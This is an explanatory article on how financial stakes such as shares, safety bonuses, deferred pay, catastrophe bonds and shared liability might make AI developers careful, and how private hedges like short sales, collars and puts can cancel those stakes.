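# Financial stakes in AI safety and the private hedges that can cancel them

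## What a financial stake is and how a private position can cancel it

A financial stake is money or property whose value to its holder depends on an outcome the holder can influence, such as a founder's shares in a company or a deposit that a builder loses if the house isn't finished. Some people have proposed using stakes to make AI developers careful. If company leaders, safety staff or even autonomous software agents lose money when a system causes harm, they have a reason of their own to prevent it. This works only if they still bear the loss when it comes. Financial markets offer holders many ways to hedge, which means passing a loss to somebody else while keeping the asset. A person who has hedged may look committed but have little left to lose.

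### Why money stands in for observation

Economists describe delegated work in terms of a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, who does it. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026), a paper on handing work to AI systems, gives the usual account, in which the agent makes the effort, the principal gets most of the benefit, and a rational agent cuts corners because the principal cannot see the effort. This loss of care is called moral hazard. The term was used earlier in insurance, and Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, uses it for the weaker incentive to take care once an insurer has taken on the risk. In both settings, one person makes choices that others cannot see, and someone else bears the consequences.

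Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, traced the problem to the fact that a contract can depend only on what the parties can observe. If a board could observe every decision a chief executive made about testing, it could require the right decisions and penalise the wrong ones, and no stake would be necessary. Boards, investors and regulators see much less. They cannot tell whether an engineer studied the test results or skimmed them, but they can usually tell whether an accident happened, so they make money depend on that.

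An insurance deductible, the part of a claim that the policyholder pays, is a familiar small-scale financial stake. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes a householder whose precautions affect the chance of a break-in but not how much the thieves take. The best policy charges the householder a fixed sum for each break-in and has the insurer pay the rest, because the size of the loss carries no information about the precautions. A stake can therefore prompt care without matching the harm, as long as it depends on the event that care would have prevented.

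Companies mostly create stakes with shares and share options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. Companies grant options to improve performance by tying pay to the share price, according to *Executives and hedging* (Schizer, 2000). Shares and options behave differently in a disaster. Suppose an executive has an option to buy a share at $50, and the share now trades at $60. Exercising the option today yields $10. If the price drops to $45, or even to $5, exercising it yields nothing. Someone who owned the share itself would lose another $40 as the price fell from $45 to $5. An executive paid mainly in options therefore has a large stake in success but a rather small one in whether a setback becomes a catastrophe.

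Vesting determines how long the stake lasts. Shares or options vest when they become the employee's to keep, and an employee who leaves earlier normally forfeits them. People tend to sell at about the time their equity vests. Edmans (2019), in *The long term consequences of short term incentives*, reports a high correlation between the equity that vests in a given quarter and the equity that executives sell. Holmström calls the quick sales that companies allowed in the 1990s "clearly unsound" and thinks current vesting periods may still be too short, since a longer period lets information that arrives late affect pay. This matters for safety because a flaw in a system may surface years after release, when the people who approved the release have already sold their equity.

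Stakes also expose people to risks that have nothing to do with how careful they are, which explains most of the demand for hedging. An agent paid in shares gains or loses with interest rates, rivals and luck as well as with anyone's diligence. Hu and Black (2006) point out in *Empty Voting and Hidden (Morphable) Ownership* that executives and founders often have their careers and most of their savings in one company. Wanting to shed some of that risk is prudent and not in itself a sign of bad faith. But a contract that protects against bad luck usually also removes the penalty for carelessness.

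### Net exposure

Net exposure is what a person gains or loses from an outcome across all of their positions. Suppose a founder holds $100 million of stock in an AI company, and a serious accident would halve the share price. With no other position, the founder would lose $50 million. Now suppose the founder also shorts $60 million of the same stock, which means borrowing shares worth $60 million, selling them, and promising to return the same number of shares later. If the price halves, the founder can buy those shares back for $30 million and keep the other $30 million. This reduces the founder's loss from $50 million to $20 million, even though the founder still owns all of the original shares.

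If a holding is worth S, a short position in the same asset is worth H, and the price falls by a fraction d, the holder loses d × (S − H). If the price rises by d, the holder gains the same amount.

| Short position | Accident halves the price | Good news raises the price by half |
|---|---|---|
| None | loses $50 million | gains $50 million |
| $60 million | loses $20 million | gains $20 million |
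| $100 million | no change | no change |
| $120 million | gains $10 million | loses $10 million |

The short sale reduces the founder's financial incentive to take care. Suppose another round of testing would lower the chance of the accident by three percentage points and cost the founder the equivalent of $1 million in delay and lost business. For the unhedged founder, the testing is worth 3 percent of $50 million, or $1.5 million, and a founder who considered only money would pay for it. After the short sale, it is worth $600,000, and the same founder would skip it. The founder in the bottom row of the table would profit from the accident.

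A short sale is the simplest instrument, but investment banks also sell insiders tailored contracts that have much the same effect. These include collars, which keep the value of a holding between a floor and a cap, and prepaid forwards, which pay the insider cash now for shares to be delivered later.

Insurers that take over a risk sometimes also monitor the policyholder. Trout lists the tools they have for restoring care: deductibles, premiums that reflect the individual risk, inspections, and refusal to cover or to pay. A dealer on the other side of a founder's share hedge has less reason to monitor, because dealers tend to offset such exposure themselves, as Hu and Black note, for instance by selling the same shares short. The loss is then spread among investors in the market who have no contract with the founder and no right to inspect anything. To that extent, moral hazard is worse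 in a hedge than in an insurance policy, where at least one party has both a reason to monitor and the means.

Even an unhedged stake covers only part of the harm, and hedging shrinks it further. A company or a person cannot lose more than they own, which lawyers call being "judgment-proof", and Trout counts this cap on losses as a source of moral hazard in its own right. A company's stake also leaves out the harm it could do to others. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models AI companies that race through a dangerous period of development without hedging. A catastrophe at any one of them destroys the stakes of all, yet each company weighs only the danger to its own. In an illustrative baseline, three racing companies finish the period in 18 months, but would take 69 months under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff. In that baseline, the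 contest for commercial leadership accounts for more of the gap than the danger to others that each company ignores, and the joint payoff itself leaves out losses to the public.

### Selling, hedging and holding something that happens to offset

A founder can have low net exposure because they sold shares, hedged them, or already owned an asset that gains when the shares fall. These are quite different for anyone trying to rely on the stake, though people often conflate them because the arithmetic is the same.

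A sale reduces a founder's shareholding, and anyone who learns of the holding learns of the reduction. The CFA Institute's *The Ethics of Hedging by Executives* (2013) gives three reasons why executives often prefer hedging to selling: to put off capital gains tax, to avoid sending investors a bad signal, and to get round restrictions on sales. Hu and Black add that a hedged holder also keeps the shares' voting rights.

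Hedging leaves the visible holding unchanged. *Implications of Executive Hedge Markets for Firm Value Maximization* (Çelen and Özertürk, 2006) describes an equity swap in which the manager deposits shares with a bank, which takes the return on them and pays the manager the return on something else, such as a bond. The swap simulates a sale, but the manager can still describe the shares as a personal holding. In the paper's model, the shareholders set the pay, then the manager trades, and only then does the manager decide how hard to work. A stake that was real when the parties agreed it can therefore be cancelled by a hedge before it affects the manager's effort.

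This is why hedging matters more to outsiders than the alternatives. Investors, staff and regulators treat a large holding as a kind of promise that the holder will lose money along with them if things go wrong. They may notice if the holder sells, but if the holder hedges instead, they go on relying on the promise even though the holder no longer shares the risk.

An older asset may unintentionally offset a stake. A safety engineer who joins an AI company might still own shares in a rival where they used to work, and those shares could rise if the new employer had an accident. Hu and Black call a person's shares, combined with any contracts on those same shares, "net economic ownership". They then add related assets, such as stock in another company, to get the person's "overall economic interest", which can be zero or negative.

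Their main example includes both kinds of offset. In 2004 the hedge fund Perry owned seven million shares of King Pharmaceuticals when another drug maker, Mylan, agreed to buy King at a high price. Mylan's own shares fell sharply on the news, and its shareholders still had to approve the deal. Perry bought 9.9 percent of Mylan, becoming its largest shareholder, and hedged the whole position with swaps and other contracts, which brought its net economic ownership of Mylan to zero. Counting the King shares, its overall interest in Mylan was negative, because the more Mylan overpaid, the more Perry stood to make. A list of Mylan's shareholders would still have shown Perry as the investor with the most to lose from a bad deal. Mylan eventually abandoned the purchase because of accounting problems at King.

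The engineer's old shares would weaken care just as much as a new hedge of the same size, even if the engineer didn't buy them as a hedge. The remedies differ, because an employer can ask about existing assets on the first day, whereas an employee can take out a new hedge at any time afterwards.

American law already distinguishes some of these acts in its rules on securities made from loans. A firm that packages loans into securities must keep some of the credit risk. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Allocation of risk retention to an originator*, it may not sell the retained part or take a position that "in any way reduces or limits the financial exposure". It also may not borrow against the retained part unless the lender can pursue the firm's other assets. Otherwise, if the securities collapsed, the firm could keep the borrowed money and leave the lender with the collateral. The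 rule permits positions in a broad index if, among other conditions, securities from the firm's own deals make up no more than a fifth of it.

The allowance for indices has some justification. Çelen and Özertürk show that a manager can shed risk without cutting the link between effort and reward by trading a different security that is correlated with the firm's luck but not with the manager's effort. It is unclear how far this helps with AI accidents. An accident at one large developer might bring down share prices across the industry, and a founder who had bet against the industry would then profit from their own carelessness.

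### Incentive and signal

A financial stake can be an incentive, changing what its holder does, and a signal, showing other people what its holder believes. A founder with $50 million at risk has a reason to order more tests whether or not anyone else knows about the money. The stake works as a signal only if others can see it, but it can do so even when the holder has no further influence, as with a retired founder who keeps all her shares.

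Leland and Pyle (1977), in *Informational Asymmetries, Financial Structure, and Financial Intermediation*, gave the standard model of the signal. An entrepreneur knows how good a project is and investors do not. Talk is cheap, so investors look at the fraction of the project that the entrepreneur keeps, which disclosure rules allow them to observe. In the worked version of the model, the market value V of the project is

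V = K − bZ[ln(1 − α) + α] / (1 + r)

where K is the cost of the project, α the fraction kept, b the entrepreneur's aversion to risk, Z the part of the project's risk that is unrelated to the wider market, and r the riskless interest rate. The bracket is negative for any positive α, so keeping more raises the value. It is about −0.023 when the entrepreneur keeps a fifth and −0.193 when the entrepreneur keeps half, so moving from a fifth to a half multiplies the premium over cost roughly eightfold.

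Investors can believe the signal because entrepreneurs bear extra risk to send it. In the model, entrepreneurs keep more of their own projects than they would if they could prove the projects' quality. The term Z reflects this extra risk. If the project's returns moved exactly with the market, Z would be zero and keeping a large share would earn no premium, because the entrepreneur could shed all the extra risk by adjusting other investments. A private hedge on the project itself, which the model leaves out, would have the same effect. Keeping half the project would then add no risk, so the owner of a poor project could do it as easily as the owner of a good one.

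Hedging therefore weakens the incentive and the signal in different ways. The incentive shrinks as the founder's net exposure falls, whether the hedge is secret or public. The effect on the signal depends on what outsiders know. They discount the holding if they learn of the hedge, but otherwise they keep trusting a false signal. Once they suspect that secret hedges are common, they will discount every holding, including those of founders who never hedged. A hedge made after the founder's last decision about a release can't weaken the precautions taken for that release, unless the founder was already planning the hedge when making those decisions. It may still show what the founder thinks of the product.

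Even without hedging, a founder's large holding is weaker evidence of confidence that the company's systems are safe than of confidence in the company. In Leland and Pyle's model, an entrepreneur's holding signals the expected value of the project, so a founder who foresees enormous profits and a 5 percent chance of disaster may still keep every share.

Someone with the right records could add up each person's private positions and work out who would still lose money if the system proved unsafe. The calculation must specify the event, because an accident that halves the share price and one that bankrupts the company give different sums, and the date, because shares vest and hedges expire. It gives a figure for each person who could have prevented the event, which can be compared with that person's wealth and the cost of the precaution. The founder in the example loses $20 million, while a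 colleague who sold everything at vesting loses nothing on shares but might lose their job. The records are hard to get. Çelen and Özertürk observed in 2006 that lax disclosure rules, and managers' own wish to avoid attention, had kept such hedges largely private. A company's share register doesn't show them, so an entry of $100 million is consistent with every row of the table above.

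## Proposals to give AI developers a stake in safe outcomes

Shares are the usual way to give people at an AI company a stake in how its systems behave. Boards can also pay for a good safety record, defer pay for years, or make it conditional on certain future outcomes. Lawmakers could require companies to insure themselves or one another. A stake that loses money in an accident may also lose money when the company pauses to test its systems, or gain when a rival's system fails. These side effects can outweigh the intended effect.

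The table gives the direction of each arrangement, taken alone and before any hedge.

| Arrangement | Who holds the stake | What it pays on | Accident at the developer | Delay for testing | Accident at a competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shares and options | Leaders and staff | The company's value | Loses | Usually loses | May gain or lose |
| Safety bonus | Executives | A measured safety record | Loses if the measure registers it | Little effect | No effect |
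| Deferred cash | Leaders and staff | No serious incident before a set date | Loses | Little effect | No effect |
| Debt-like pay | Executives | The company's survival to a set date | Loses only if the company fails | Little effect while money lasts | Little effect |
| Profit-capped shares | Investors and staff | The company's value, up to a limit | Loses once the payout drops below the cap | Same | May gain or lose below the cap |
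| Windfall equity | Staff | AI that safely and greatly improves the world | Loses if it spoils that outcome | Waits longer | Loses if it spoils that outcome |
| Cash salary | Risk evaluators | Continued employment | No effect unless the job goes | No effect | No effect |
| Catastrophe bond | Outside investors | No defined catastrophe | Loses | No effect | Loses only under an industry-wide trigger |
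| Shared residual liability | All leading AI companies | Damages beyond one company's means | Loses up to its own means | No direct effect | Loses a share of the excess |

### Ordinary shares and the reward for speed

An accident lowers a company's share price only as far as investors expect it to harm the business, for example through lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation. A delay usually means losing sales and perhaps the lead over rivals. A competitor's accident could send customers to the company or frighten investors away from the whole industry. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), which proposes a kind of insurance against AI disasters, predicts that a severe event would bring down AI shares generally.

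The founder in the earlier example paid a fixed $1 million for extra testing. In practice, founders bear much of the cost of testing through a lower share price. Suppose the founder holds $100 million of shares and expects three months of testing to take 5 percent off their value, because a rival will launch first. Testing still lowers the chance of an accident by three percentage points, and an accident would halve the share price. The delay costs the founder $5 million and the added safety is worth $1.5 million, so testing would lose the founder $3.5 million overall. If the founder would give up only $2 million out of concern for other people, the founder launches without the extra testing.

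Now let the founder short $60 million of the shares, which leaves a net exposure of $40 million. Both effects shrink in proportion. Testing now costs a net $1.4 million, less than the founder would give up for other people's sake, and the founder tests. In general, the founder tests when

c > N(ℓ − qd)

where c is what the founder would sacrifice out of concern for others, N the net exposure, ℓ the fraction of value that the delay costs, q the reduction in the chance of an accident and d the fraction by which an accident would cut the price. If ℓ is larger than qd, the shares reward speed, and hedging them makes testing more likely. Here the founder changes course once net exposure drops below about $57 million. If ℓ is smaller than qd, the shares reward care and a hedge weakens it.

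Nobody can measure ℓ and q well for a given release, but a close race raises ℓ. In Gan's model of racing AI companies, they hurry largely because they are competing for commercial leadership, so shares in a leading lab will probably often reward speed. When they do, it may be good for safety if shareholders hedge or sell.

The effect of a hedge depends heavily on its form, though. Suppose the founder buys put options, which give the right to sell the shares at a fixed price, here 20 percent below today's. An accident then costs the founder $20 million instead of $50 million, but the founder still bears the full loss from delay. Testing therefore has a net cost of $4.4 million, excluding the price of the options, which is more than it cost with no hedge.

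### Bonuses for a safety record

A board can avoid some of this by paying for safety directly. Microsoft announced in 2024, after serious security breaches, that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on progress against security goals. Geller (2026), in *Accountability, oversight and AI*, describes a company that overhauled its approach to security after years of embarrassing hacks, and whose leaders say they now see results. It is hard to tell whether pay contributed much. Executives' pay also depends on many commercial goals, and it is unclear how much weight Microsoft now gives to security. In October 2026 the company asked shareholders to approve $90.6 million for its chief executive, Satya Nadella, about 6 percent less than a year earlier. According to Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’*, a 5 percent fall in Xbox content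 revenue had reduced his cash bonus.

In 2010, the drilling company Transocean based 25 percent of its executives' bonuses on safety, 50 percent on a cash flow measure, and the rest on new rigs and a software project, according to its *Form 10-K/A*, an amended annual report. That year, its rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven people, nine of them Transocean employees.

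The safety score gave equal weight to two figures. The recordable incident rate counted every case that needed more than minor first aid, per 200,000 hours worked, so a death counted the same as a wound that needed stitches. It was 0.74, against a target of 0.73. The potential severity rate gave each incident points for how bad it could have been, from 1 for minor first aid to 30 for a fatality. Managers at the site of the incident assigned the points, subject to review. The fleet collected 7,133 points in 2010. Even if the company scored each of the nine deaths separately, they added 270 points, less than 4 percent of the total. The severity rate was well below its target, and under the formula the safety part of the bonus came to 115 percent of its target.

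Small injuries are frequent and blowouts are rare, so both figures mostly reflected small injuries. Handrails and gloves can reduce those without making a blowout less likely. A lab that based bonuses on the share of harmful requests its models refuse, or on its number of reported incidents, could make the same mistake.

Transocean's board committee could override the formula. At the chief executive's suggestion, it set the incident-rate part to zero but left the severity part alone. This change reduced the safety payout to 67.4 percent of target and the whole bonus to 44.8 percent. EHS Today's *A Better Process Safety Management System Might Have Revealed Deepwater Horizon Deficiencies* reports that Cheryl MacKenzie, who led the US Chemical Safety Board's investigation, criticized the severity score for letting top managers collect bonuses for safety. The cash flow and new-rig measures paid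 nothing that year, so safety supplied more than a third of what the executives received. A year earlier, the committee had cancelled the executives' bonuses after four deaths.

Transocean told shareholders that by these measures it had "recorded the best year in safety performance in our Company's history". Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, asked it to support that claim, according to the company's reply (Transocean, 2011). Fortune's *Transocean's safety bonus buffoonery* (2011) put five executives' bonuses at $898,282 in total and reported that the executives would give away about a quarter of that.

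Transocean already barred its executives from holding derivatives on its shares, except those the company had issued. The executives did not need a hedge to protect their safety bonus, because the worst accident in the company's recent history barely changed the measures used to calculate it.

### Pay that comes later

Deferred pay is meant to address flaws that surface only years after a release. A company might promise an executive $2 million in five years and cancel the promise if a release they approved causes a serious incident. Clawbacks, which require people to return pay they have already received, work on the same principle but are harder to enforce. The company can defer cash or shares, but shares reward the executive for launching quickly. With cash, the executive loses money if there is an accident and has little to gain from an earlier launch or a rival's misfortune.

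However, deferred pay depends on there being no *known* incident. An executive with $2 million at stake has a reason to prevent accidents, but also to keep quiet about one or blame it on a colleague's release. The company may also be reluctant to disclose one. Somebody outside the executive's control therefore needs to decide whether an incident happened and who approved the system involved.

Debt-like pay loses value when the company fails. The simplest example is an unfunded pension, which in effect makes the executive an unsecured lender to the company. Suppose the company owes an executive $20 million in ten years. If it goes bankrupt and its creditors recover 30 cents in the dollar, the executive gets $6 million. If an accident halves the share price but the company survives, the executive still gets $20 million. Share options, by contrast, lose value when the share price falls, but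 after a deep fall they have no value left to lose. A board could combine the two so that an executive would lose money after a setback and lose more if the company were ruined.

Debt-like pay also gives little reason to launch first to the executive, who gains nothing from a soaring share price. But the pay is tied to bankruptcy, which is a poor proxy for harm. A rich company can injure many people and remain solvent. A company that depends on investors' money may go bankrupt because it delayed a product, so an executive with debt-like pay would want to hurry.

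### Profit caps and windfall equity

For some years OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, capped what its investors and employees could earn from their holdings and assigned the excess to its nonprofit parent. The cap was meant to share the wealth, and also to make investors and employees more willing to put safety ahead of profit by giving them less to gain. Weiss argues in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that such caps are "frequently ineffective or easy to circumvent".

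Caps on returns are easy to circumvent because a cap limits the return on one asset, and important investors in AI companies earn their returns elsewhere. Deals that included corporate investors supplied 89.7 percent of the money invested in generative AI startups in 2023. Many of these investors want early access to the technology, or customers for their own products. In a survey of 79 corporate venture funds that Weiss cites, only 11 percent put financial returns ahead of strategic aims. A cloud company that has reached the cap on its shares in a lab can still profit by selling the lab computing power, and may push for faster development for that reason. Insiders can also profit through other companies. Weiss points to reports that OpenAI did business, or discussed doing so, with companies in which its chief executive, Sam Altman, held interests, including the fusion startup Helion. Such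 dealings can be on fair terms and still make a cap on the insider's shares nearly irrelevant, because the insider acts on net exposure rather than on the capped position alone.

A cap that does bind can have a perverse effect. Weiss imagines a startup worth $100 million with two equal owners, Juliette, whose shares have no cap, and Romeo, whose shares do. The managers propose a safety feature. It has an even chance of raising the company's value to $120 million, by heading off lawsuits, or of lowering it to $90 million, because of its cost. Juliette's half gains $2.5 million on average and she supports it. Romeo's position depends on his cap:

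| Romeo's cap | If the feature pays off | If it does not | Average change for Romeo |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $5 million | $5 million | none |
| $50 million | $50 million | $45 million | loses $2.5 million |
| $500 million | $60 million | $45 million | gains $2.5 million |

With the middle cap, Romeo has a financial reason to veto a feature that would help both the company and the public, because he, like a lender, bears the losses and misses the gains. The same aversion would make him oppose a reckless launch. If a launch had an even chance of raising the company's value to $130 million or lowering it to $75 million, Juliette would gain $1.25 million on average and Romeo would lose $6.25 million. A cap near the expected payout therefore discourages gambles in general, and whether that helps depends on whether the gamble is a safety investment or a release. Weiss's example covers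 only safety investments, and risky releases seem at least as common in a race.

Windfall equity would pay its holder a large sum only if the company, or in another version anyone in the world, developed AI that safely and massively improved human life. The version that pays on anyone's success is attractive because the holder has no financial reason to beat a competitor and loses the payout if a competitor causes a disaster. Under the company-only version, the holder still has a financial reason to race.

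Under both versions, windfall equity pays nothing after a catastrophe and nothing if the developers conclude that a system is too dangerous and abandon it. A holder who considered only money would therefore rather continue a project with a 30 percent chance of a windfall and a 70 percent chance of disaster than abandon it. The holder would accept a delay that raised the odds of success, if it was not too long, but would resist a permanent halt. For the equity to pay out, somebody would also have to decide, perhaps decades later, that the world had massively improved.

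Despite its similar name, the Windfall Clause is a different proposal, in which a company pledges to donate a large part of its profits if they become enormous. Its supporters hoped it would make the AI race less intense by reducing what the winner keeps and giving the losers a share. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* argues that it could instead intensify the race. A chief executive who owns 10 percent of a company can normally spend 10 percent of its profits. If the company pledges half its profits, that personal share falls to 5 percent, but the chief executive may gain control over how the pledged 50 percent is given away. Someone with strong political views might well prefer that. This concern is reasonable only if managers choose the recipients. Paying the money into an independent trust would reduce it, and executives would have less reason to race if every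 company named the same recipients in advance.

### Cash or shares for the people who raise the alarm

The staff who test a model for dangerous abilities and the leaders who decide whether to release it usually receive much of their pay in shares, so a warning that stops a release could cost them a lot of money. The simplest remedy is to pay them in cash. Their only financial interest in whether the model is judged safe would then be keeping their jobs.

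A company could afford to pay evaluators in cash instead of shares. If each of fifty evaluators earns $900,000 a year, two-thirds of it in shares, replacing the shares with cash would cost $30 million a year. It may be harder to decide who counts as an evaluator, and to let people move between that work and other jobs once their pay differs.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, considers the strongest objection to be that evaluators who own shares lose money by raising an alarm, which makes the alarm more credible. Suppose an evaluator has $2 million in shares and a warning would cut their value by 10 percent, or $200,000. If the evaluator would pay $4 million to prevent an accident, the warning is worth giving only if it lowers the chance of an accident by more than five percentage points. Colleagues who know about the shares can infer from a warning that the evaluator is at least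 that worried. They can infer less from a warning by someone who would lose no money by giving it.

The arithmetic also shows a drawback of making warnings credible this way. The evaluator stays silent about any danger below five percentage points, even though a company should hear about a 4 percent chance of a catastrophe. The warning is also credible only if the evaluator stands to lose money on its shares. If it has privately hedged them, issuing a warning costs it nothing, even though it appears to.

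The objection also has a social side. Evaluators who work on the same terms as everyone else are part of the company, and their colleagues may listen to them more readily than to a separate group they see as outsiders. Weiss finds something similar on boards. Directors with no financial interest in a startup have fewer conflicts of interest, but they often know less about the technology than the founders, and investors who control the startup's money or computing power can press them to give way.

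One reply is that how evaluators are paid should not matter, because a well-run company would estimate the risk and take steps it had fixed in advance, whatever a warning cost the person who gave it. Greenblatt agrees with this ideal but does not expect companies to live up to it. He would find the case for shares fairly good if he were confident that all evaluators were incorruptible altruists, but given what he knows of the actual companies, he still favours cash. Cash seems right for the people who produce the estimates, because a company can discount a warning but cannot act on one that nobody gave. It is unclear how much of the problem lies with evaluators who keep quiet and how much with leaders, still paid in shares, who don't want to listen.

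A more radical idea is to pay evaluators nothing until events prove them right, and then award a huge prize. That would exclude capable people who need an income, and those who could afford to wait might have another source of money that influences their judgment.

### Catastrophe bonds, and when insurance removes the stake

Companies can hold stakes as well as people, but requiring them to carry insurance, an obvious way to make them pay for harm, also transfers their losses to insurers. At the time of the Deepwater Horizon explosion, Transocean had a $15 million deductible, a further $50 million layer insured through its own subsidiary, and $950 million of outside cover above that, according to its letter to the regulator. Between about $65 million and about $1 billion, further damages would have cost Transocean little directly as long as the insurers paid. They might not have paid in full,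 since the oil company BP and its partners laid claim to the same policies. A precaution that cut the cost of a spill from $900 million to $200 million would have saved money mostly for the insurers.

AI Frontiers argues that ordinary insurers have so far been unable to cover extreme AI accidents because they have no past losses to price from and one disaster could exhaust their capital. It proposes using catastrophe bonds, which already spread the cost of hurricanes and earthquakes. An AI developer sets up a separate legal entity, and investors put money into it as collateral. The developer pays them a yearly coupon, much like an insurance premium. If a defined catastrophe happens, the entity releases some or all of the collateral to pay for the damage, and the investors lose that money.

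The trigger for a payout could be a court's award of damages, which is accurate but slow. It could be a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a certain amount of resources on its own, which is quick but hard to define well. Or it could be total AI losses across the industry, which avoids arguments about whose system was at fault but weakens each developer's incentive to prevent harm, because all of them share the cost of one company's failure. A mixed design would put money in escrow after a measurable event and pay it out once a court confirmed liability.

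On its own, the bond is a hedge for the lab, so the proposal tries to restore the lab's stake through the price. Independent assessors would rate each developer's safety practices on a Catastrophic Risk Index, and developers with poor ratings would pay a surcharge. AI Frontiers assumes an expected loss of 2 percent of the collateral a year. Investors in novel risks also want a premium of several times the expected loss. The proposal uses four to six times, which brings the total coupon to 10 to 14 percent. Five labs paying about $10 million each could support $350 million to $500 million of cover.

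These figures can be used to work out when the price would be enough to keep a lab careful. Suppose a lab has $100 million of cover and investors want four times the expected loss on top of the loss itself. If the lab becomes careless and the expected loss rises from 2 to 3 percent, a fully informed market raises the coupon from 10 to 15 percent, which costs the lab an extra $5 million a year. Without insurance, the same carelessness would have added only $1 million a year to its expected losses. The bond can therefore make carelessness five times as expensive, provided the index reflects the added danger. If the assessors detect only a fifth of that danger, the two costs are equal. If they detect less, the lab has less financial reason to be careful than it had without the bond. If the price is flat, the lab has no financial stake in avoiding losses within the covered range. Even $5 million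 is a small sum for companies that, by AI Frontiers' estimate, already spend hundreds of millions a year on safety and compliance.

The investors have a stake but no control over the lab. They contribute by demanding information and charging for risk. AI Frontiers expects some of them to combine the bonds with bets against technology shares, which would pay out in the same kind of disaster that would wipe out their collateral. These investors would still want a good price, but they would have less reason to examine any one lab closely. AI Frontiers treats this hedging as an attraction of the market because it would draw in buyers, but it would also weaken the monitoring that is supposed to make up for the lab's lost stake.

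### Making rivals pay

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) would give each leading AI company a stake in its competitors' accidents. If one company caused a catastrophe and could not pay all the damages, the others would have to cover the rest. The proposal is based on the state funds in the United States through which insurers pay the policyholders of a failed insurer.

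Suppose an accident causes $30 billion of damage and the company responsible can pay only $10 billion. Its four rivals split the remaining $20 billion in proportion to how risky each one is, so a rival that accounts for 40 percent of their combined risk pays $8 billion. Under ordinary equity, this rival might have welcomed the accident as a chance to win customers, but the $8 billion charge gives it a reason to prevent one. Friedman expects companies in that position to share safety tools, agree on standards and audits, and monitor one another. They might also form mutual insurance funds that charge safer members less.

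Friedman suggests estimating riskiness from measures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. These are easy to check, but they mostly reflect how big a company is. A large company that tested twice as thoroughly would still owe the same share of the bill, so its reward would have to come from fewer accidents. Monitoring may also be hard, because competitors guard the details a monitor would want to see. The whole arrangement depends on courts holding AI companies liable.

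Spreading the loss could also make the company at fault less careful. Friedman's main answer is that the other companies pay only after it has exhausted its own means, so it bears as much of the loss as it can. It might be wise for them to pay sooner if the company's collapse would put its technology in worse hands. In that case they could lend it the money, to be repaid over time.

A company's financial stake influences its decisions only by affecting the people who make them. If a company loses $8 billion under shared liability, its chief executive feels the loss through shares, bonus or reputation. An executive who has hedged the shares is largely protected from a fall in their price, however much the company pays.

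### Limited wealth and extinction

Two limits apply even when nobody hedges. The first is that the holder of a stake can't lose more than they own. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, and an AI system could help someone release a worse virus. Suppose a company worth $500 billion could spend $10 billion on a precaution that lowers the chance of a $16 trillion disaster by one percentage point. The precaution is worth $160 billion to the public but only 1 percent of $500 billion, or $5 billion, to the company, so the company would decline it. The company would still take an equally effective precaution that cost less than $5 billion, so a limited stake fails only for expensive precautions, such as a long delay in a race. Shared liability raises the limit to the combined wealth of the industry, which is still finite.

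The other limit is that money is worthless in an outcome that nobody survives. In a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts that Friedman cites, the median respondent put the chance of an AI-caused extinction-level event at 5 percent. People already have very strong reasons to avoid such an event, and shares add nothing to them, because if everyone died, shareholders would be no worse off than employees who had been paid in cash. But shares do add to the reasons for going ahead. Suppose a researcher's holding will be worth $10 million more if the company launches this year instead of next, and that launching early adds one chance in a thousand of extinction. The danger outweighs the money only if the researcher values their own and everyone else's survival at more than $10 billion. If the researcher sells or shorts nine-tenths of the holding, the figure drops to $1 billion. Where extinction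 is the main worry, ordinary equity only encourages speed, so reducing it is an improvement.

The same limit affects the price of catastrophe bonds. AI Frontiers suggests that charging labs for poor safety practices could make even extinction less likely. The charge would come early enough to matter, since a lab pays its coupon before anything has gone wrong. But investors have no reason to charge for the risk of extinction, because they would not be alive to miss their collateral. They would charge only for disasters that leave someone alive to collect the payout, so the bonds would reduce the risk of extinction only to the extent that precautions against those disasters also prevent extinction.

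## How collars, forwards, swaps and other hedges work

A founder who wants to shed the risk of a large shareholding can choose among several contracts, most of which a bank will customize. They differ in how much of a fall in the share price they cover and in what the founder gives up in return. Suppose the $100 million holding from the earlier examples consists of one million shares at $100 each. An accident that halves the share price would then cost an unhedged founder $50 million.

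### Puts and collars

The founder can pay the bank a fee, called a premium, for one million put options, each giving the right to sell one share at $90, the strike price, up to a set date. If the shares fall to $50, the founder can either sell them to the bank for $90 each or keep them and take the $40 difference in cash. The loss is capped at $10 million plus the premium, however far the shares fall. If the shares rise, the puts expire worthless and the founder keeps the whole gain. The founder owns the shares throughout and can vote them.

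The drawback is the premium. A three-month put of this kind costs about $3.30 a share under the Black–Scholes model, the standard formula for pricing options. This assumes an interest rate of 4 percent and a volatility, which measures how widely the share's returns vary over a year, of 40 percent. At that price, the founder would pay $3.3 million for three months of cover. The CFA Institute estimates that holding puts continuously can reduce a 10 percent return on shares to between zero and 6 percent. It considers puts more sensible ahead of a single risky event, such as a regulator's decision. A founder worried about a particular model release could buy puts that cover only the weeks around it.

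In a collar, the founder pays for the put by selling the bank a call option, which gives the bank the right to buy the founder's shares at a higher fixed price, here $115. On the same assumptions this call is also worth about $3.30, so the two premiums cancel and the founder pays nothing at the start, which is why bankers call this a zero-cost collar. If the shares fall to $50, the put pays $40 million and the founder loses $10 million instead of $50 million. If they rise to $150, the call costs the founder $35 million, which leaves a gain of $15 million instead of $50 million. Between $90 and $115 neither option pays, and the founder gains or loses as much as without the hedge.

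Like an executive paid in options, a collared founder therefore has little stake in whether a setback becomes a catastrophe. The payoff has the same shape as buying a call at the lower price and selling one at the higher price, as moontower points out in *collar shopping*. The cap has a more welcome effect, because it limits the reward for winning a race. If a launch took the shares to $150, the collared founder would earn only $15 million, while a founder who had only bought puts would earn $50 million, less the premium.

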